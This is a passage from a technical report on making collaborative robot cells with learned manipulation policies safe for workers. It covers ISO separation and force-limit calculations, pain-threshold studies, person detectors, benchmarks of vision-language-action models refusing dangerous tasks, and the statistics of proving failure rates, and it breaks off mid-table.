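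The speed formula also assumes that the arm keeps a constant speed during the reaction time, but a policy may command an acceleration just as somebody approaches. Suppose the arm is 1 metre away and moving at the permitted 0.56 metres per second. If it accelerates at 5 metres per second squared for the 0.15 seconds before the brakes act, it reaches 1.31 metres per second. The person could then walk 1.08 metres before the arm stopped, which is more than the distance between them. The safety controller therefore has to limit acceleration, or the calculation has to use the highest speed the arm could reach during the reaction time. The controller or the calculation also has to account for changes in direction, since the policy can turn a sideways movement into an approach.

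Frequent pauses also affect the policy. A recorded program resumes where it stopped, but the training data for a policy built from smooth demonstrations may include no images of the arm stopped mid-reach beside someone's hand. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer et al., 2025) studied this with diffusion policies, which produce a short sequence of movements by refining random numbers step by step. The policies received camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so that a halted arm gave them much the same input as a moving one. The safety layer slowed or stopped the arm without taking it off the policy's path.

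Across three simulated tasks, the policies succeeded in 69% of trials with this braking and 70% without it. In a real task, an arm sorted red blocks while a person picked up green ones. It succeeded in 80% of 30 trials when it braked along its path, but in 43% when a different safety layer steered it away from the person. The steering often took the arm to positions that the demonstrations had not covered. Braking therefore seems to disturb a policy much less than steering does, at least if the designers have prepared the policy for pauses. Braking might disturb a policy more if it receives speed measurements.

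The experiment also shows why an integrator can't rely on the policy to keep the robot away from people. Without a safety layer, the sorting policy broke the separation rule in 67% of time steps, even though it was trained on human demonstrations.

A pause can also make the policy's last commands out of date. If the arm stops partway through a one-second chunk of commands and a worker moves the bin, the rest of the chunk will send the gripper to where the bin used to be. The control software should discard the rest and request a new chunk from fresh images. SSM protects only people, so it won't prevent a collision with the bin, but that collision could throw brackets at somebody standing at a permitted distance.

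### Detecting people

The person detector is now the critical safety function. If it misses someone, the speed limit stays high and the arm may not stop in time, however good the brakes are.

Certified laser scanners are the conventional choice for detecting people. A scanner can't tell a person from a pallet, so the robot stops for either. Stopping for pallets reduces production time, but the scanner doesn't need to recognise anybody. The intrusion allowance has to cover how far a worker can lean in above the scanned plane.

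Radar detects movement from changes in reflected radio waves, and it works through dust that would block a scanner's view. Parma and colleagues see it as a promising source of the speed and acceleration data their method needs. In their experiments, though, they used a combined radar and camera sensor only to check the position measured by the main camera.

Stereo cameras can protect a volume rather than a plane. Two cameras a known distance apart record slightly different images, and the shift between them gives the distance to each visible surface. The technical specification IEC TS 61496-4-3 (IEC, 2022) covers stereo devices that detect people or parts of people. For anything it leaves out, it refers to IEC TS 62998-1, a more general specification on sensors that protect people. IEC TS 61496-4-3 does not set the size or layout of the detection zone, so the integrator still has to work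 out the separation distance. Parma and colleagues report that certified products that track people in real time have started to appear since IEC TS 61496-4-3 was published.

Trained detectors could give more detail, such as where each hand is. Bricher and Müller tested four types on images from a camera that also measures depth. For each, they measured the longest delay between an event and the arm slowing down, and the error in the person's estimated position. They then timed a robot tightening three screws on an engine block while a worker did other jobs there.

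| Detector | Longest delay | Walking distance in that time | Depth error | Average cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box around the person | 370 ms | 592 mm | 399 mm | 24.8 s |
| Outline of the person | 559 ms | 894 mm | 334 mm | 25.6 s |
| Position of the joints | 305 ms | 488 mm | 206 mm | 22.8 s |
| Outline of each body part | 812 ms | 1,299 mm | 151 mm | 22.8 s |
| Laser scanner | | | | 27.0 s |

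The best of the trained detectors shortened the cycle by about 15% compared with the scanner, but this was a small feasibility study with one worker and one task, repeated ten times for each method. When the worker came close, the arm slowed to speeds that should make contact harmless instead of stopping, so the researchers left the braking distance out of their calculation. A cell that permits no contact would gain less.

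Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, used learned software both to move the robot arms and to watch for people. Two arms inserted and soldered cables on an electric motor production line for 5 hours and 10 minutes without a fence, completing 108 motors. A neural network used data from a 3D laser sensor to estimate which parts of the surrounding space were occupied. The robot stopped if anything entered its workspace and slowed to 70% of its speed if something was in a zone extending 0.3 to 0.6 metres beyond the table.

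The monitor worked throughout as people loaded and collected parts, but its settings would not satisfy the separation formula on their own. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second crosses the outer zone into the workspace in less than 0.4 seconds. Kim and colleagues also relied on limits for safe contact, and describe the monitor as a research prototype rather than a certified safety system. The monitor responded only when more than 0.1% of a zone was occupied. In a zone of two cubic metres, that is two litres, several times the volume of a hand, so a hand alone might not have stopped the arm. Five hours is also far too short to show that the failure rate is below the required one in a million hours.

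### Hidden, crouching and crowded people

In Bricher and Müller's tests, the detector that locates joints worked poorly when something partly hid the body. Both detectors that locate body parts had difficulty detecting the outstretched arms of a seated person far from the camera. At 6 metres, the depth error for some body parts exceeded half a metre. The detector that draws a box around a person failed to detect people in certain poses.

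The safest rule is to treat any space the sensors can't cover as occupied. If a stack of pallets blocks the view of a corner, the separation distance has to be measured from the hidden point nearest the robot. This may slow the arm whenever a pallet arrives, so an integrator may prefer to add a second sensor, or to mark out a place for pallets and block it off from people. A sensor that reports only recognised people makes the rule harder to apply, because a report of no people could mean either an empty floor or a blocked view.

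The cell needs a sensor that can detect a body at any height, because workers may crouch. A scanner near the floor will usually detect a crouching worker's legs, but a trained network may not recognise the shape. The integrator can test the network by having people kneel, bend and carry boxes in front of the detector, but can't test every combination of posture, clothing and background.

When several people are present, the safety function has to base the robot's speed limit on the person in the most danger, who isn't always the nearest, because the arm may be moving towards somebody further away. A network that locates people's joints may also attach one person's arm to a colleague's body. Testing a detector with one person doesn't show that it works with a whole shift team, so the number of people stated in the handbook should not exceed the number covered by the tests.

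### Evidence for PL d from a trained detector

A stop that protects people normally has to reach PL d, which means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, made a serious attempt to show that a trained detector can meet this figure. Their system works in four steps:

1. A neural network locates 13 joints of a person's body in the images from two cameras, and the system calculates their positions in space.
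2. A second network predicts where the joints will be over the next 0.4 seconds.
3. The system draws a sphere around each predicted position, large enough to contain the real joint 99.99% of the time. It sets the size using recordings in which the real positions are known, a technique called conformal prediction.
4. A safety layer lets the arm continue only if it can stop without touching the space the person might occupy.

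To estimate the failure rate, the researchers collected the test predictions in which a joint ended up outside its sphere. They replayed these errors 265 billion times in simulation, with the person at random positions around an arm doing a pick-and-place task. In four cases, the arm hit the person after the safety layer had approved the motion. At 900,000 checks an hour, this gave an upper bound of 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour at 99.999% confidence, just within the range for PL d.

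The bound depends on how much time people spend in the arm's path. In the simulation, the person was there for 2.3 minutes of each hour. If the failure rate rises in proportion to that time, three minutes an hour would push the bound above the limit for PL d, and 23 minutes would put it in the band for PL b. Someone who works beside the arm all day could easily spend that long in its path.

Thumm and colleagues also count failures more leniently than one would for a gate switch. A failed switch counts as dangerous even if nobody opens the gate that day, but they count a failure only when the arm hits someone, so their figure already benefits from the hours when people are elsewhere. An integrator who used low exposure to justify a lower required performance level and then cited this figure would be counting low exposure twice.

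The recordings, from the public human-movement collection Human3.6M, are also a narrow sample. The test data came from one person, and the sphere sizes were based on half of another person's recordings. The researchers removed movements faster than 2 metres per second because the ISO calculation assumes nobody moves faster. The statistical guarantee holds only if the people in the cell resemble those in the recordings, and a worker in a thick coat behind a bin may not.

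The system checks for unfamiliar images. When it detects one, it uses its earlier prediction of the person's movement instead of stopping the arm at once. This makes interruptions rarer, but the guarantee does not cover these reused predictions. The system also assumes exactly one person is present.

Even a perfect failure rate would not be enough for PL d. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) lists the other elements, including the safety circuit's layout and redundancy, the share of dangerous faults the equipment detects in itself, and resistance to a single cause disabling several parts at once. Thumm and colleagues acknowledge that their system has only one channel, so a single fault could disable it. They call their result "necessary but not sufficient" for PL d. A second channel would need a different kind of sensor, since a copy of the network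 would miss the same people.

Larger spheres can improve the figure. When the researchers used one cautious scale for all joints, the bound fell to 1.9 × 10⁻⁸, but the typical volume around the person grew more than fourfold. The arm would slow down more often, losing some of the time that a trained detector is meant to save.

For now, an integrator can more easily defend a cell in which a certified sensor enforces the separation distance and a trained detector has no part in the safety function. The trained detector could slow the arm earlier than the certified sensor requires, or help engineers improve the layout. Bajrami and colleagues' trained camera system did the latter, recording where people stood and recommending a protective field, which a safety engineer then had to review and test. An error in the camera system could lead to a poor recommendation but could not switch off the scanner.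 The companies insisted on keeping the two systems separate in this way before they allowed the camera into their cells.

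## Allowing contact: power and force limiting

Under speed and separation monitoring, the example arm has to stand still once a person is within about half a metre. A worker who lifts finished brackets off the fixture while the arm sorts in the bin is closer than that. Power and force limiting (PFL) lets the arm keep moving because it permits contact within limits that depend on the part of the body touched.

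ISO 10218-2:2025 distinguishes two kinds of contact. In a transient contact, the arm hits a body part that can move away, as when the gripper knocks a forearm aside. In a quasi-static contact, the arm traps the body part, as when it presses a hand onto the fixture. Annex M gives limits for both in 29 body regions. The annex is only informative, but Hartmann and colleagues consider it essential in practice because the main text refers to it.

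According to Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, the values come unchanged from ISO/TS 15066. Under that specification, a transient contact lasts less than half a second, and its limits are twice the quasi-static ones, except at the skull, forehead and face, where the limits do not increase.

Force and pressure limits both apply, because the corner of a bracket can exceed the pressure limit at a force that would be harmless from a padded surface.

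### Turning a force limit into a speed limit

The integrator cannot set the force of a collision directly and has to calculate which speed keeps it below the limit. ISO models the collision as two masses connected by a spring. The mass m_R represents the part of the arm's inertia involved in the collision, m_H represents the body part, and the spring, with stiffness k, represents the tissue between them. The calculation has four steps.

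1. The arm hits the resting body part at speed v. The spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed, which is m_R × v / (m_R + m_H) because momentum is conserved.
2. By that moment, the masses have lost kinetic energy of ½μv², where μ = m_R × m_H / (m_R + m_H). The quantity μ is called the reduced mass.
3. The spring has stored that energy. A spring that pushes back with force F holds F²/2k.
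4. Setting the two energies equal, with F at its limit, gives the highest permissible speed: v = F / √(μk).

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the stiffnesses, masses and quasi-static force limits from the specification. ISO calculates the arm's effective mass, m_R, as half the mass of its moving parts plus the payload. If the bracket arm has 20 kilograms of moving parts, a one-kilogram gripper and a two-kilogram bracket, m_R is 13 kilograms.

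| | Hand | Chest | Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force limit, trapped | 140 N | 140 N | 65 N |
| Force limit, free to recoil | 280 N | 280 N | 65 N |
| Stiffness k | 75 N/mm | 25 N/mm | 75 N/mm |
| Effective mass m_H | 0.6 kg | 40 kg | 4.4 kg |
| Reduced mass μ | 0.57 kg | 9.8 kg | 3.3 kg |
| Speed limit, free to recoil | 1.35 m/s | 0.57 m/s | 0.13 m/s |
| Speed limit, unable to move at all | 0.14 m/s | 0.25 m/s | 0.07 m/s |

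The arm is allowed to hit a free hand more than twice as fast as the chest, even though both have the same force limit and the chest is softer. The hand is so light that the arm knocks it away before the force builds up. If the hand is lying on the fixture, it can't move away, and the arm's speed limit falls by about 90%.

These speeds are relative to the person. If a worker reaches towards the arm at half a metre per second, the arm may move towards the hand at no more than 0.85 metres per second.

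The last row of the table treats the trapped body part as infinitely heavy, as Zanella and colleagues recommend. ISO/TS 15066 lowers the force limit for a trapped hand but keeps the hand's mass at 0.6 kilograms, which allows a speed of 0.68 metres per second. By the same model, an arm moving that fast would press an immovable hand with about 670 newtons, nearly five times the limit. Zanella and colleagues are right that the specification may underestimate the risk to a trapped hand.

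A short blow to a hand that already rests on something fits neither kind of contact well, since the hand can't recoil but the force peak lasts less than half a second. Kirschner and colleagues (2022), in their paper *ISO/TS 15066*, set out four interpretations of the specification for such a case. If the hand is treated as immovable and the transient limit of 280 newtons applies, the bracket arm could move at 0.28 metres per second. Depending on the interpretation they use, two careful assessors could choose speeds that differ by a factor of two. The lower speed is safer because the arm may keep pressing after the first blow. The arm also needs a safety function that limits the force of its motors or stops it on contact.

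Some researchers object that the speed limits are far too strict. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi, 2023) gives two reasons, one of which is that the specification assumes a fully inelastic collision, in which arm and body do not bounce apart. Zanella and colleagues answer this well by pointing out that the force peaks when the tissue is most compressed, before any bounce.

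A stronger objection is that the half-mass rule often overestimates the arm's effective mass, which depends on the arm's pose and the direction of impact. In some poses, however, the effective mass is higher than the rule gives, and the calculated speed is then too high.

The bracket arm would exceed the body limit for the face at about half the standard's fixed reduced speed of 250 millimetres per second, and the limit for a trapped hand at little more than half. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) interprets the final draft of Part 2 as treating any contact below 250 millimetres per second as safe, but the body limits do not support this for this arm.

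### Where the limits come from

The limits are meant to keep contact at or below the onset of pain, well short of injury. DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body* summarises part of the evidence, a University of Mainz study. The researchers tested 100 healthy people aged 18 to 66, 40 of them metalworkers, at 29 places on the body. A machine pressed a small probe against the skin with steadily rising force to find when it began to hurt, and a film on the probe recorded the pressure.

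Pain thresholds varied widely between participants. At the pad of the index finger, the median was 58 newtons, but a tenth of participants felt pain at 35 or less and a tenth only at 102 or more. At the chewing muscle, the median was 15 newtons. The 50-newton limit for Class I robots, which Ferraro and colleagues trace to Mainz research, therefore does not guarantee painless contact with the face. The 140-newton limit for the hand is also not enough by itself, since that force through the probe would have hurt more than nine in ten participants at the fingertip. The pressure limit has to cover such cases.

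DGUV notes that the results were used in drafting ISO/TS 15066. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) states that the results supplied only some of the limits. The limits for blunt contact came from a literature survey and were preliminary.

*Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (Han et al., 2022) describes the third quartile of the measured values as the usual basis for a limit. Three quarters of the people tested would already have felt some pain at that level. In the paper's own tests, on 40 people and 29 body parts, the values for pain onset were lower than those in ISO/TS 15066, and the values for maximum bearable pain were higher. The existing limits therefore seem to allow contacts that hurt a little.

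The reply to this criticism is that slight pain comes well before injury. In Mainz, 12,047 measurements produced 16 bruises, all minimal. Han and colleagues found minor bruising in very few people, even after pressing until the pain became unbearable. A worker might still reasonably object to a machine that hurts a little several times a shift, and neither study tested repeated slight pain of this kind. Zanella and colleagues point out that standards have done little to address repeated or sustained contact.

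Pressing slowly with a probe also differs from a blow, so Behrens and colleagues tested both on 112 people of working age at 28 places on the body. For impacts, they used a pendulum weighing 6.5 or 16.5 kilograms, roughly the effective mass of a robot arm. They released it from slightly higher each time, raising the speed in steps of 0.05 metres per second (0.01 at the head), until the person reported slight pain. Participants wore sleep masks and headphones so they would not tense their muscles before the blow.

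Thresholds differed between men and women in some body regions, so Behrens and colleagues built a statistical model that sets limits for a given mix of men and women. In an earlier project by the same institute, DGUV's *Follow-up tests to the BGHM Study "Collaborative Robots"* (2018), researchers struck 20 more volunteers with a pendulum. They combined the results with older data to set limits for 21 body parts, and estimated the rest from parts with similar tissue.

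The doubling for brief contact has some direct support. Han and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, put the typical pain threshold for impact at about twice that for clamping. But they tested only two places on the body, and they note that most earlier studies covered only clamping. Park and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, tested 15 places on the body in 90 men and no women.

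All these participants were adults or of working age, and those in Mainz were healthy. DGUV warns that the results do not readily apply to sick people. The results are even weaker evidence for a child on a factory tour, so an integrator who lets visitors reach the arm cannot rely on the limits.

### Keeping contact away from the head

The 2025 edition requires a specific risk assessment for contact with the head or face, which Hartmann and colleagues say the older specification emphasised less. The requirement makes sense because the speed limits for such contact are low. Zanella and colleagues calculated them for the Panda, a light arm made by Franka, without a tool or load. The arm may move at only 0.15 metres per second if it might hit a face that can recoil, and at only 0.10 metres per second if it might also trap the head.

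The published table gives the neck a force limit of 150 newtons, which makes it look less sensitive. But the doctors advising Behrens and colleagues ruled out any tests on the neck muscle, because a blow there could damage nerves that control essential functions. An impact limit for that muscle therefore has to rest on slow pressing or on comparison with other tissue, and an integrator should treat it with suspicion.

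Few cells could work at 0.10 metres per second, so it is more practical to keep heads out of the arm's reach. In the bracket cell, a position limit in the safety controller could hold the gripper and elbow below shoulder height, and a raised table edge could stop a worker from leaning in. An operator who crouches for a dropped bracket still needs the panel below the tabletop, and the arm must not be able to reach past its edge.

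### Measuring each contact

The calculation gives a starting speed, and Part 2 now requires the integrator to then measure force and pressure in contact events. Annex N describes how to take these measurements, and ISO/PAS 5672, published in 2023, also sets out test methods. The integrator first lists every foreseeable contact. For the bracket cell with a recorded program, the list might include the gripper pressing a hand onto the fixture, the bracket pinning fingers against the rim of the bin, and the robot's elbow swinging into the chest of someone at the loading side.

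At each contact point, the integrator puts a measuring device where the body part would be and runs the program so that the robot hits it. The device contains a force sensor behind a spring matched to the stiffness of that body part, with a layer of damping material in place of soft tissue. A film records the pressure. If a reading is over the limit, the integrator lowers the speed, rounds an edge, adds padding or moves the fixture, then measures again. The handbook must state the limits, contact areas and effective masses.

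These measurements also depend on the moving mass of the measuring device. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022), a collision study of padded robot covers, used a device with a moving mass of 5.3 kilograms, almost nine times the effective mass of a hand. If the bracket arm hit that device at 1.35 metres per second, the model predicts a force of about 720 newtons, compared with 280 on a free hand. An integrator who ignored this difference would slow the arm far more than necessary. But correcting for recoil when the hand cannot move away would be dangerous, because it would underestimate the force.

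The measurements cover only the contacts on the list, so any contact left off goes unmeasured. Hartmann and colleagues note that integrators choose the critical points from experience, and suggest that simulation could help find them. If the robot runs a recorded program, a simulation can replay the whole path and find every place where a gap closes.

### When the policy chooses the contacts

A learned policy does not follow a fixed path. It may reach the fixture from the left on one cycle and from above on the next, bringing the elbow close to a pillar that was not on the list of possible contacts. It may grip a bracket by its flat side, leaving the sharp edge pointing at the worker. Recovery motions are even harder to list. After a failed grasp, the policy might push down into the bin, drag a tangled clump across the table or wiggle a bracket that has jammed in the fixture, perhaps with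 a worker's finger behind it. Retraining can change any of these motions.

More testing with the same method does not solve the problem. An integrator could film a thousand cycles and measure every contact that seemed possible in them, but the next cycle might contain a new one. The integrator can instead make the safety case independent of the path by setting limits that hold whichever contact happens and measuring at those limits.

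The first of these is a speed cap for the worst pose, load and body part. Zanella and colleagues calculated the Panda's effective mass at points on a 5-centimetre grid, in 20 directions at each, with the tool pointing straight down. An integrator could do the same for the bracket arm. A learned policy may tilt the gripper, so the calculation should cover other tool angles, and it should use the heaviest load the gripper can hold. With four tangled brackets instead of one, m_R rises to 19 kilograms, and the limit for a trapped hand falls from 0.14 to 0.12 metres per second.

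At that speed, a round trip between a bin and a fixture 0.8 metres apart takes more than 13 seconds, but a cell that makes 600 picks an hour has six seconds for each. Limiting the workspace can recover much of the speed by removing places where the arm could trap someone. For example, the integrator could move the fixture away from the pillar, keep the gripper high enough above hard surfaces except in a small guarded zone, and shield the worker's legs with the table. If the head is also out of reach, the chest then sets the limit at 0.49 metres per second, and the same trip takes just over three seconds. The safety controller has to enforce these boundaries and the lower speed inside the guarded zone.

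Under a pressure limit, the permissible speed grows in proportion to the contact area, as Zanella and colleagues show, so a gripper with broad, rounded, padded surfaces can move faster. Fingers that wrap round the bracket and cover its edges however the policy holds it would remove the worst contact. If they cover the edges only in a good grasp, the worker's protection still depends on which grasp the policy chooses, so the safety case again relies on the policy.

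The last restriction is on which objects the robot may handle. A measurement made with a bracket in the gripper does not apply to a screwdriver someone left in the bin. The integrator can list the permitted objects and feed the bin through a chute or sorter that passes nothing else. Using the policy's own camera to reject foreign objects is a weaker safeguard, because the camera software would then be part of a safety function.

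Control software can also make an arm behave as if it were lighter in a collision. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi designed such a controller to allow higher speeds within the limits and demonstrated it in simulation. If a safety case depends on those speeds, the controller becomes part of a safety function.

Even with good limits, an arm under PFL moves slowly when nobody is near, because its speed must always be safe for contact. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* describes earlier proposals to use speed and separation monitoring while people are far away and limit force only when they are close. Switching methods this way suits the bracket cell, where a worker might collect parts for ten seconds every few minutes.

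### What a force limit does not cover

PFL is hard to apply to the sharp bracket, even at walking pace. If the edge touches one square millimetre of skin, as in the Class I example, a force of about 2 newtons produces 185 newtons per square centimetre, the median pain threshold measured at the fingertip in Mainz. Doubling that threshold for brief contact and using the stiffness of the hand gives a speed limit of about 2 centimetres per second. The spring model was not designed for cutting, so the true limit is uncertain, but no useful speed is likely to be safe. Behrens and colleagues note that ISO/TS 15066 does not allow sharp shapes on the surface of a PFL robot, and they excluded such shapes from their tests.

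A hot casting may burn skin even in a light touch at a permitted force, because the severity of a burn depends on the casting's temperature and how long it touches the skin. Part 2 has a new annex on the hazards of grippers and tools, and refers to ISO 13732, a separate series of standards on contact with hot and cold surfaces. If a part can burn someone, the integrator needs a cover, a cooling station or a barrier.

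Limiting the arm's force does not protect people from a load that falls from overhead. In the two-mass model, the hand can absorb about half a joule before the force reaches the transient limit, while a bracket dropped from a metre lands with 20 joules. The remedies are a gripper that holds its load when the power fails and a boundary that keeps the load from passing over people's hands and feet.

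These hazards are predictable when the cell handles only brackets, because the integrator can list sharp edges, falling parts and pinched fingers and deal with each. A VLA that accepts any written instruction could be asked to cut open a sack with the knife on the bench, or to hold a part while someone drills into it. The gripper might be able to do both tasks even though nobody has assessed them.

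Hartmann and colleagues count 22 types of task that Part 2 requires the integrator to consider, up from 10 in the 2011 edition. The additions cover the whole life of a cell, from commissioning and software integration to disposal. The list helps an integrator remember the technician who changes the gripper. It is less useful for open instructions, because it divides the work into stages and depends on someone being able to say what the robot is for. A change of application is one of the 22 types, and with an open-ended policy, anyone who types a new instruction may be changing the application without a risk assessment.

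### Do the policies refuse dangerous tasks?

A VLA that has learned from large amounts of text and images might recognise a dangerous request and decline it. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests this with pairs of tasks that need almost the same movement, where one task is safe and the other is dangerous. In one pair, the robot hands a baby either a harmless object or a dangerous one. In another, it inserts an object into either a harmless slot or a power socket. If a policy does both tasks in a pair, clumsiness can't explain its failure to refuse the dangerous one.

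The full collection has 51 scenarios, and the main comparison used ten pairs. Chen and colleagues trained four VLAs on 1,000 demonstrations of the safe tasks only. As the models got better at those tasks, they also got better at the dangerous versions. The team then ran one of the models, π0, on a real Franka arm with soft mannequins and other harmless stand-ins, 100 times per condition.

| π0 on a real arm | Safe task completed | Dangerous task completed |
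|---|---|---|
| Trained on safe tasks only | 46.0% | 39.6% |
| Trained on refusals as well | 47.4% | 0.4% |
| Handing objects to a baby, safe training only | 89% | 82% |
| Handing objects to a baby, with refusals | 83% | 0% |

The first row is evidence against relying on a model's general knowledge. The small gap between 46.0% and 39.6% may not reflect any caution, because the dangerous versions were unfamiliar and the robot sometimes fumbled them. In simulation, π0 completed the dangerous task in 33% of attempts but came within a step of completing it in 61%.

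The results in the second row are much better, and refusal training barely reduced performance. However, the refusal examples came from the same kind of paired scenario as the tests. The remaining simulated failures clustered where the safe and dangerous versions looked alike, such as handing objects to a baby, so the model may have learned which scenes to avoid without learning to recognize danger in general. The scenarios are also domestic, with stoves, pet bowls and wallets, so they provide little direct evidence about factories.

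Chen and colleagues also tried a separate vision-language model that checked the request and the scene and could make the arm hold still. In their category-by-category test, it caught an average of 77% of the dangerous cases. It caught every electrical and fire hazard, but none of the cases in which the robot would damage or throw away someone's property.

Models fail more often on subtler hazards. In *LIBERO-Safety*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 75 simulated tasks in five groups, each at three levels of difficulty. For one group, they showed a still image and an instruction to two models designed to reason about robot tasks, and asked whether the action was safe.

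| Dangerous instructions refused | Openly harmful | Physical hazard to foresee | Hidden trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboBrain2.0 | 80% | 40% | 20% |
| RynnBrain-CoP | 56% | 72% | 36% |

Each figure rests on only five tasks, repeated ten times, so the differences between the two models mean little. Both models refused about a third or fewer of the requests that hid the danger, which are the ones a well-meaning worker is most likely to make. Neither model was moving an arm in this test, so it shows only whether a model can spot a hazard when asked. A policy carrying out a task may not check for one.

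The other groups tested movement. Cui and colleagues trained eight VLAs on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations and had them work around simulated obstacles, including human hands holding objects. The best model, π0.5, finished without breaking a safety rule in 51% to 59% of attempts, depending on the difficulty, and collided in 10% of attempts at the hardest level. Many of its other failures were harmless, because the arm hesitated until time ran out or got stuck in an awkward pose. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that simulation leaves out much of what matters in a contact, including how real hands move and how late the arm's commands arrive.

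An integrator can use refusal training as an extra, but if the safety case relies on it, refusal becomes a safety function. Restricting operators to a fixed list of instructions, as for the Machinery Regulation, is safer. Each instruction then needs a risk assessment, and software outside the policy must reject anything not on the list.

A list of allowed instructions limits the wording, but not what the arm picks up. Cui and colleagues observed policies grasping the wrong object, firmly and without collision, when several objects looked alike. In the bracket cell, a robot told to "put the brackets in the fixture" could pick up a knife that someone left in the bin, so knives have to be kept out of the bin.

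## Whether testing a learned policy can support the safety claim

The shared cells described so far do not rely on a learned policy to protect people, and their arms stop or run slowly as a result. An integrator who has watched the bracket policy steer around workers for months may want to remove the scanner and claim that the policy will not hit anyone. The policy would then be the safety function and would normally need PL d, or fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Component failure rates do not cover a network's mistakes, so the integrator would have to run the policy and count its failures.

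### Three million hours without a failure

Suppose dangerous failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of no failure in T hours is then e^(−λT). The integrator wants a test that a policy with λ = 10⁻⁶ would pass only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−λT) equal to 0.05 gives T = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ, or about three million hours.

| Rate to rule out, per hour | Grade reached | Hours without a failure | One robot, day and night | 1,000 robots |
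|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | PL b | 300,000 | 34 years | 12 days |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | PL c | 1 million | 114 years | 6 weeks |
| 10⁻⁶ | PL d | 3 million | 342 years | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁷ | PL e | 30 million | 3,420 years | 3.4 years |

One robot would need about 340 years of continuous testing to demonstrate PL d. A thousand robots could do it in about four months, but only if someone were always within reach of each arm, because testing with nobody nearby can't show whether the policy would hit a person. If people are within reach for six minutes of each hour, the thousand robots need more than three years.

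Even a policy with a tenth of the permitted failure rate has a 26% chance of failing at least once in three million hours of testing. After one failure, the integrator needs 4.7 million test hours in total to support the same claim.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the 95% describes how rarely an unacceptable system would pass. It is not the probability that a policy that passes is safe. Suppose 1,000 policies take the test, of which ten are ten times better than required and the rest are slightly worse. About seven of the ten good policies would pass, along with about 50 of the others, so only about 12% of the policies that pass would meet the requirement.

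### Hours that count for less

The formula assumes that every hour is an independent trial, but a thousand robots running the same network share its blind spots, and robots in the same building face the same lighting, work clothes and work habits. Suppose the 1,000 robots stand in 20 factories, and that in one factory out of 50 the afternoon sun blinds the policy's camera and the arm soon hits somebody. The chance that none of the 20 factories has this problem is 67%, so the fleet will probably finish the test without hitting anybody. Running it for another year in the same factories adds almost no evidence about this kind of problem. Twenty factories without a collision show, at 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 14% of factories have such a problem.

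*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) finds that ignoring even slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, produce seriously misplaced confidence. A related analysis, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), finds that when the other evidence is weak, a cautious assessor's confidence can fall as failure-free runs accumulate, because a very long failure-free record may mean only that the runs resemble one another.

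The test participants also have to resemble the people who will enter the cell. Test staff know what the robot does and tend to stand where they should, unlike a night cleaner or a visitor.

No responsible company would test the policy around people for three million hours without other protection, so the scanner stays on and stops the arm before many of the policy's mistakes can reach anyone. Engineers then have to judge, for each stop, whether the policy would have avoided the person by itself. They can simulate what would have happened without the stop, but the result depends on how they model people's movements. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes the same difficulty with safety monitors in self-driving cars, where a safe outcome after braking does not show that the braking was necessary.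 The paper also shows that logs recording failures without their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. A robot's log therefore has to distinguish a needless stop from one that prevented an injury.

### What the 2026 evaluations measure

Researchers have begun to score learned policies on safety as well as success, almost always in simulation. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 policies on two existing sets of tasks. Eighteen did tabletop tasks from LIBERO, with 200 episodes in each of four groups, and nine did kitchen tasks from RoboCasa-365, with 50 episodes in each of 18 types. An episode counted as unsafe if the robot broke any of eight rules, such as pressing on furniture with more than 200 newtons, pushing a neighbouring object more than 5 millimetres, or tilting a held object by more than 15 degrees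 while carrying it. A rule did not apply where the task required breaking it, so a robot could tilt a bottle to put it in a wine rack.

The 15 tabletop policies that succeeded more than 90% of the time still broke a rule in 18% to 28% of episodes. In the kitchen, 38% to 56% of each policy's successes were unsafe. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 finished 82% of its kitchen episodes and GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 finished 43%, but each was safe in about half of its episodes. Some of the violations are due to the tasks or the thresholds, since every success by every policy broke a rule in one task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter. The gap between success and safety also appeared outside simulation, in a small trial on a real arm where 4 of 26 successes were unsafe.

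*SafeStage* (2026), which evaluates safety before, during and after a task, also found that policies frequently finish tasks while violating safety rules. These results support the warning by Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, against treating task success as evidence of safety.

None of the scenes in SafeVLA-Bench contains a person, so its scores measure how carefully a robot treats furniture and objects. *HARP-Bench* (Zhou, Zong and colleagues, 2026) adds an animated person who might hand the robot something, do part of its job, pick up an object it needs, or work nearby on something else. The researchers tested four learned policies on 37 tasks, 100 times each. They also tested a conventional planner that received the person's exact position and current activity from the simulator.

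| | Finished without touching the person | Touched the person | Time spent within 10 cm | Average closest approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 10% | 10.2% | 8.0% | 13.3 cm |
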